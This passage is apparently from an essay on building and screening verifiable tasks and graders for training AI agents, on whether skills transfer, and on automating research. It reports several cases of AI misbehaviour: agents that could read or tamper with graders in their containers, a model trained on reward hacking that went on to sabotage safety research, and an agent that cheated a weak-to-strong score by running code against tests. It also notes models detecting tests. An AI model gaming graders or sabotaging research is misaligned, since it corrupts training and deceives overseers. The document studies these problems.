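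A passing reference solution shows that someone who already knows the answer can complete the task, but not that the instruction and the environment contain enough information to work it out. One pylint task required a function named `get_annotation`, and its reference solution passed even though the issue never mentioned that name.

One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, unless a second annotator has solved it without seeing the answer. Using models instead of a second annotator is cheaper. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build simulated personal computers and tasks that combine websites, message services and local files. Agents drawn from 18 combinations of model and harness make six attempts at each task, three of them with a hint, and at least one attempt must succeed.

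In one accepted task, an audio-visual technician needs the right surge protector for an equipment rack. The agent has to compare stock lists and specifications, put the best unit in a shopping cart and message a colleague. Two units have identical listed specifications, and only the product photographs show which one fits the request. The agent succeeded in one of three attempts with a hint and in none of three without one. Because the hint came from the task's hidden explanation, this is weaker evidence that the task can be solved than a success without a hint would be. Wang and colleagues later tried 24 combinations of model and harness, and at least one combination solved each task.

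### Good alternatives must pass and shortcuts must fail

A successful attempt counts as evidence only if the grader grades it correctly. *UI-Mate* therefore tests each grader on two more finished states, which an agent prepares without relying on the reasoning behind the original task. The grader must reject the first, which is a plausible but wrong result. In an office move, this could be a plan that gives two people the same desk. The grader must accept the second, which is a correct result that differs from the reference, such as a plan that swaps two teams between equally suitable rooms. If either test fails, the software may repair the grader, the environment, the reference or the instruction, then repeats all the tests.

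Running only the reference solution cannot reveal a false fail, in which the tests reject a correct solution. As Prime Intellect points out, a developer's repair passes the developer's own tests by definition, even if those tests require a particular error message that no other programmer would write.

Builders also have to check whether the agent can reach the answer or the grader. R2E-Gym's containers include grading tests that an agent can read, and Multi-SWE's include the grading scripts. This is harmless if the agent works elsewhere, but during reinforcement learning it works in that container. Prime Intellect hides the files until the attempt is over. It describes this as mitigation rather than a guarantee, because the grader still runs in the container where the agent worked, and the agent could have tampered with something there. It plans to move grading to a separate container.

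Wang and colleagues test the judges as well. The grading program must agree on all six attempts with a judge model that reads the record and a judge agent that inspects the computer before and after. The researchers then tell the judge agent that an independent audit reached the opposite verdict. If the judge agent accepts this and rewrites the grading program, the task fails the test. The judge agent's advice is used to revise grading programs, so an easily swayed judge could damage a good one.

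Graders that survive such screening still make mistakes. In *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer model examined each grader for desktop tasks, and a second agent tried it out in a live container. Experts later checked ten attempts in each application area and agreed with the graders 82.5% of the time. If the false-pass and false-fail rates were both 17.5%, J (1 minus the sum of the two rates) would be 0.65, and the training signal would be about two-thirds as strong as a perfect grader's.

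### Choosing tasks by pass rate

The earlier formula for groups with equal scores also gives the chance that a group has mixed results, which is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ for pass rate p and n attempts:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | Over 99% |
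| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

Eight attempts at a task with a 2% pass rate are usually wasted because they all fail, but 64 attempts usually include at least one success. This is consistent with the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, which was 2% to 3%, also described as one success in 64 or 128 attempts. However, a task with a true pass rate of 2% will by chance have no successes in 64 attempts 27% of the time, and none in 128 attempts 8% of the time.

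Practitioners retire tasks at a pass rate of around 70%, probably because the model has less left to gain from them and the computing is better spent on harder ones. The formula doesn't explain this cutoff, because 94% of groups of eight still have mixed results at that rate, the same share as at 30%.

A minimum pass rate also offers little protection against broken tasks. If a task is impossible and its grader wrongly passes 3% of attempts, the measured pass rate is 3% and the task qualifies.

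Pass rates also depend on the model. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes families of tasks at five levels of difficulty, and another, GPT-5-mini, attempts each task 20 times. The system accepts a task if the pass rate falls within a target range. A stronger model, GLM-5.1, later attempted the same tasks:

| Level | Target pass rate | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 |
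|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–100% | 93% | 96% |
| 2 | 60–80% | 76% | 93% |
| 3 | 40–60% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 20–40% | 41% | 86% |
| 5 | 0–20% | 25% | 79% |

GLM-5.1's median pass rate on level 5, the hardest level, was 98%, so for half of those tasks, a group of eight attempts would include both passes and failures at most 15% of the time. The set had been well matched to a different model and was of little use for training GLM-5.1.

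A task's pass rate also changes as a single model improves, so Lv and colleagues keep measuring it during training. They first drop tasks with pass rates outside a range such as 10% to 90%. After each round, they update the estimated pass rates of the tasks they used and choose most of the next batch from tasks near 50%. They draw a fifth of each batch at random from the remaining tasks. Their model scored 68.7% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, with this sampling method and 63.7% without it.

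A strict minimum pass rate would discard tasks that are too hard at first but can become useful later. Wang and colleagues' smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, initially succeeded in 0.38% of attempts at their test tasks. They trained it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts before starting reinforcement learning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of zero from the start, alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to learn from them.

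### How many tasks survive

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks, then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task. They found one for 48.6% of the tasks. Simple checks for broken links and invalid data raised the figure to 53.2%. The figure reached 94.8% when language models also checked for missing steps and contradictions and the software repaired the problems they found.

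The researchers then trained small agents on the raw and repaired websites and tested them elsewhere:

| Training websites | WebShop | MiniWoB++ | Part of WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 29.6% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Repaired, rewarding only completed tasks | 37.2% | 48.5% | 14.7% |
| Repaired, also rewarding partial progress | 43.8% | 55.4% | 18.6% |

Repair accounts for about half of the total gain on the first two tests, but its effect on WebArena is within the margin of error. These agents have fewer than 10 million parameters and choose from a list of possible actions on each page, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a large language model.

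Zhang and colleagues also put faults back into the repaired websites one type at a time. Faults in the content, such as placeholder text, had been the most common but often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did the most damage, because the agent got no reward however well it behaved. A builder with limited time should therefore look first for faults that make a task impossible.

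Lv and colleagues generated over 24,000 desktop tasks and kept nearly 3,000, or about one in eight, after filtering out both faulty and unsuitable tasks. Wang and colleagues accepted 53% of their candidates, which left 341 tasks that had gone through an average of 2.5 rounds of revision.

Wang and colleagues generated new training data with one of their five tests removed at a time to find out which tests mattered. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts. The outside average in the table covers three established agent benchmarks.

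| Test removed | Corrections per task | Outside average | Their own test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.3% | 21.6% |
| The starting state fails | 0.05 | 31.1% | 3.1% |
| All the judges agree | 1.09 | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 1.16 | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| The task is not too easy | 0.39 | 32.6% | 7.6% |
| The judge resists pressure | 0.18 | 32.7% | 13.6% |
| *Model before training* | – | 29.5% | 0.4% |

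The full set of tests gave the best average, but some of these differences are probably noise. The starting-state test led to only about one correction per 20 tasks, so it is hard to see how removing it could lower the score so much. Each version used newly generated tasks, and one batch may have been better than another. The results on the three outside tests were also mixed. On desktop tasks, the model trained with all five tests scored slightly below the untrained model.

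The effect of agreement among judges is more plausible. It led to many corrections. Without it, the model's average score on outside tests was lower than before training, and the model may have been imitating failed attempts that a faulty grader had passed.

### What screening removes

These tests favour tasks with an outcome that nobody disputes, but not necessarily short or simple tasks. GLM-5.2 needed 80 model calls on average to attempt one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solves only about 60% of them.

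Requiring judges to agree on several attempts rejects many more tasks than requiring them to agree on one. In the earlier invented example, three reviewers agreed on 94% of leap-day repairs and 44% of office-move plans. If they had to agree on all of six independent attempts, about 70% of the leap-day tasks would survive, but less than 1% of the office-move tasks. Builders can revise a task that fails, as Wang and colleagues do, but the easiest revision is to make the request more specific.

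*UI-Mate* removes ambiguity in both training stages. A judge model rejects recordings of ambiguous tasks for imitation, and the software can rewrite the instruction for reinforcement learning. But the paper also notes that people routinely leave out which template to use, how to name a file and where to put it, because explaining everything can take as much effort as doing the work. The researchers therefore also train the agent to follow a recorded demonstration. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The recording showed a stronger agent completing the same task, so it supplied much more than the user's preferences.

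Ambiguity was also the rarest of the nine ways the *General Agent* system made tasks harder, and it took a limited form. In one request, a pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure, "nothing intense at all". The database lists a prenatal massage with medium pressure and a couples massage with light pressure. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts and usually booked the prenatal massage when it failed. The grader marks that booking wrong because of the pressure listed in the database, but a receptionist might well have recommended the prenatal massage, or asked. The agent can't ask, because the customer told it to book without checking first.

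The pass-rate filter makes the problem of unfair grading worse. The builders wanted a task that GPT-5-mini would pass at most 20% of the time. A grader that rejects reasonable answers lowers the pass rate, as a hard problem does, so the filter will select unfair tasks along with hard ones.

Screening also tends to remove requests that can't be met. Zhang and colleagues' software keeps repairing a website, adding missing buttons and steps, until every task on it has a solution. On real websites some requests can't be met, and a good agent recognises this and reports it. A builder who wants to teach this has to create impossible requests on purpose and make an accurate report the correct outcome. The task then has a reference solution that passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.

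A task with an ambiguous request can be kept in a similar way if a simulated user has the missing detail, as in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. This doesn't work if the user has no settled preference, because the grader has no definite fact to check.

Builders can measure what their filters discard. *UI-Mate* labels each task by the skills it needs and tracks how often the filters reject each kind. It treats a high rejection rate as a sign of faulty tasks or environments, and it counts long tasks separately so that a large number of short ones doesn't hide a shortage of long ones. Prime Intellect publishes the tasks it excludes, so anyone could have experts attempt a sample and find out how many were broken and how many were sound but had an inadequate grader.

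## Whether skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over

An agent that has practised only on tasks a program can grade may also get better at tasks no program can grade. If this usually happens, the shortage of complex tasks in training sets matters much less, because builders can train agents on whatever tasks they can check and expect other abilities to improve too.

Some skills probably carry over. To fix the leap-day bug, an agent has to reproduce the fault before changing anything, remember what it has tried and check its own work, and the same habits would help it plan an office move. But somebody planning a move also has to keep deciding what to work on and when the result is good enough. Fixing the bug gives the agent no practice at either decision, because the problem is specified in the bug report and the repair counts as good enough when the tests pass.

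### From one checkable task to another

DeepSeek tested whether its synthetic planning tasks prepare a model for different work. It started with V3.2-SFT, a version of V3.2 with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and trained it only on tasks like the trip from Hangzhou. It turned off the model's long written reasoning so that longer reasoning could not explain the results. It then ran three outside tests. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, it operates real applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

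Scores rose substantially on all three tests, although DeepSeek plots the gains without stating their size. It also tested V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, and found that this training did not improve results on the same tests. So planning trips helped with customer service, while fixing code and searching the web did not, probably because the planning tasks and the three tests all require an agent to call unfamiliar functions, read what they return and meet stated conditions. The comparison is rough, though, because V3.2-Exp is an earlier model and not a copy of V3.2-SFT trained on different tasks.

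The finished V3.2, which trained on every kind of task together, scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe and 38.0% on MCP-Mark. Kimi K2 Thinking, another open Chinese model, scored 35.6% and 20.4%. DeepSeek takes V3.2's scores as evidence of generalisation because its reinforcement learning included none of the environments or tools in these tests. The scores are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking differ in many other ways.

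DeepSeek doesn't rely on skills carrying over from one area to another. It trained a separate specialist model for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, then used their output to train the final model. It would have much less reason to do this if training in mathematics also made a model good at searching the web.

Results from 2026 on smaller models are similar. Training on generated logic puzzles improved results on school mathematics, training on copies of websites improved results on live ones, and training on simulated personal computers raised the average score on three outside benchmarks.

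All of these tests have automatic graders, so they show that practice on some checkable tasks helps with other checkable tasks. An agent could make the same gains by getting better at meeting stated conditions without getting better at noticing unstated ones. The web design study is a partial exception, because designers preferred the trained model's pages even in unfamiliar task families. But judge models supplied much of the reward, so the study doesn't show what the model would have learned from programmed checks alone.

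### Does mathematics teach anything else?

Mathematics is the oldest and easiest source of checkable tasks, so it matters whether training on it improves other skills. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) evaluated more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas, including science questions, planning, coding and following instructions.

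The developers had used different data and methods, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, some by imitating written solutions and some by reinforcement learning. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, whereas those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the models' internal activity and word choices much more. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that the model already makes, while imitation trains it to write like someone else.

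The experiment suggests that the poor carry-over among the 20 models was due more to how developers trained them than to mathematics as a subject. Many experiments with agents, including those on rebuilding programs and on copies of websites, used imitation, so they may understate how much reinforcement learning on the same tasks would carry over.

One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but "don't transfer as well to other capabilities". The founder may well have seen results that laboratories don't publish, but also sells a product that competes with cheap mathematics problems. Barber and Denain describe the benefit of training on code as already demonstrated. A researcher they interviewed wanted tasks that build on common skills instead of unrelated tasks, which would be good advice if skills carry over better between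 similar tasks.

Unwanted behaviour can carry over as well. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research, although no grader had rewarded sabotage. A flaw in a grader for simple tasks can therefore affect how an agent behaves on complex tasks it was not trained on.

### Giving agents an open research question

When no program can grade an agent's work, a qualified person has to read it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. Each paper's own authors, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up their findings because they weren't online.

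The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access for each question. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tabular data | Reviewers' main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Conclusions did not follow from the evidence |
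| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense writing that hid what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Little advantage over earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Some new methods, but mostly built on earlier work |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | – |

The agents struggled more with carrying out the research than with choosing directions, which were much like those the human authors had taken. They tested their ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

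These failures involve decisions that builders of training tasks usually make in advance. In a coding task, the tests determine what counts as enough evidence that the bug is gone, and the agent can stop when they pass. But a researcher has to decide whether an experiment is convincing and whether to start again with four days left. It is plausible that training on tasks with preset tests contributes to these failures, but this is unproven because Kirgis and colleagues did not compare models with different training.

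The agents failed even though they received feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored limits on the paper's length, which a program could check instantly. Some of the trouble therefore came from failing to follow instructions and to change course over a long project. Builders could reward both skills with fairly ordinary checks.

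Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's coding software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, such as Fable 5, which could well do better.

Earlier attempts to measure research by AI systems used ordinary peer review, and the systems did better. In 2025 a workshop accepted one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and a major conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, prepared with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also unreliable. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter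 of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

Agents can do well on long, messy projects that have a clear end point. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed human help once, after forgetting where some credentials were. The project took many steps and involved an outside company, but the agent could tell it had succeeded once the app was in the store.

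METR has also begun to test judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff have high standards for such tests, so a less demanding user might still have found the designs good enough.

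### Is there a "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they believe there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt that success on verifiable tasks shows how close AI is to automating AI research. The essay, which announces their new research organisation, supports the claim mainly with the two rejected papers. All three also worked on that study, so it isn't independent evidence.

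The rejected papers are good evidence of a gap, at least for the models in the study. They can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take the same kind of test at two different times. The researchers plan to repeat their tests regularly, which could show whether it is.

Older evidence doesn't show a clear trend. Neither METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks nor its study of software maintainers established that the gap was growing. These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks, because labs train models on other tasks too. DeepSeek, for example, mixes tasks graded by rules with general requests graded by rubrics in a single training stage. If a model trained this way gets better at open-ended work, either kind of task could be responsible.

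Faster progress on checkable tasks could widen the gap even if open-ended abilities keep improving at their old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

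The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
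| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress as it would have at its earlier rate. METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much that evidence adds to the case.

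Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The index does not measure whether a model chooses good research questions or recognises a weak experiment, so it would look the same whether those abilities had improved at the old rate or twice as fast.

The assessment contains indirect evidence that skills carry over. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, models that learned largely from checkable tasks are already making research much faster, even though research as a whole is open-ended. But the models could be doing this by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and judge the results. That division of labour would fit the rejected papers, in which the agents managed the engineering but not the research.

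How far AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much of the work needs human judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that judgement could be such a bottleneck. If people have to choose and assess every experiment, they eventually become the slowest part of the process as coding gets faster. Whichever side is right about the next year, the other could still be right about what current models do badly. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

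### Safety research that can be scored

Uneven abilities are a particular concern for AI safety research. A benchmark can show within a day whether a change has made a model better at programming. Honesty is harder to measure because researchers have to find out how the model behaves when it detects no oversight, and a good score may only mean that it detected the test. If AI mainly speeds up research with clear scores, it will speed up work on capabilities more than much of the work on safety.

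Researchers can respond by choosing safety problems that do have a score. Wen and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents one such problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and "weak-to-strong" experiments imitate this with two models. A weak model labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is a training method that lets the stronger model do better than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

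share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

The strong model's best score is its score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model's best score is 80%. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers have the correct answers and can hide them from the agents, so a program can score any method an agent proposes.

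Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and submit methods for scoring, recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours. In the invented example, the student would score 64.6% with the humans' method and 79.4% with the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues group this task with searches for faster training code, as long tasks that are scored automatically. They also note that the human comparison was limited.

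The agents' best method transferred unevenly to new settings. On new data it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, though that was still twice the humans' original result. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had searched for methods that worked on particular small models and data, and some of what they found probably worked only on those.

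The agents also exploited the score. In a task of judging whether code was correct, one agent found that it could get the answer by running the code against tests, which defeats the purpose of learning from a weak teacher. The researchers recognised this as cheating because they understood the problem well. Such cheating would be harder to spot in a project where agents produced hundreds of unfamiliar methods.

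The score is also only a proxy for the real goal. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have the hidden correct answers, so they could not calculate how much of the gap they had recovered. They would have to judge from other evidence whether a method that worked on small models would still work, a judgement much like the one the agents lacked in the rejected papers.

Ding and colleagues find the same dependence on automatic checks in research agents generally. In AlphaEvolve, a program tests the agent's proposals. Where no program does this, the evidence that outsiders need is often missing. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported method of checking that their results were new.

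Expert review, which Kirgis and colleagues used to test AI research, could also measure progress on safety questions that have no score. Training on such reviews would be much harder, because each one takes an expert days and a training run needs tens of thousands of grades.
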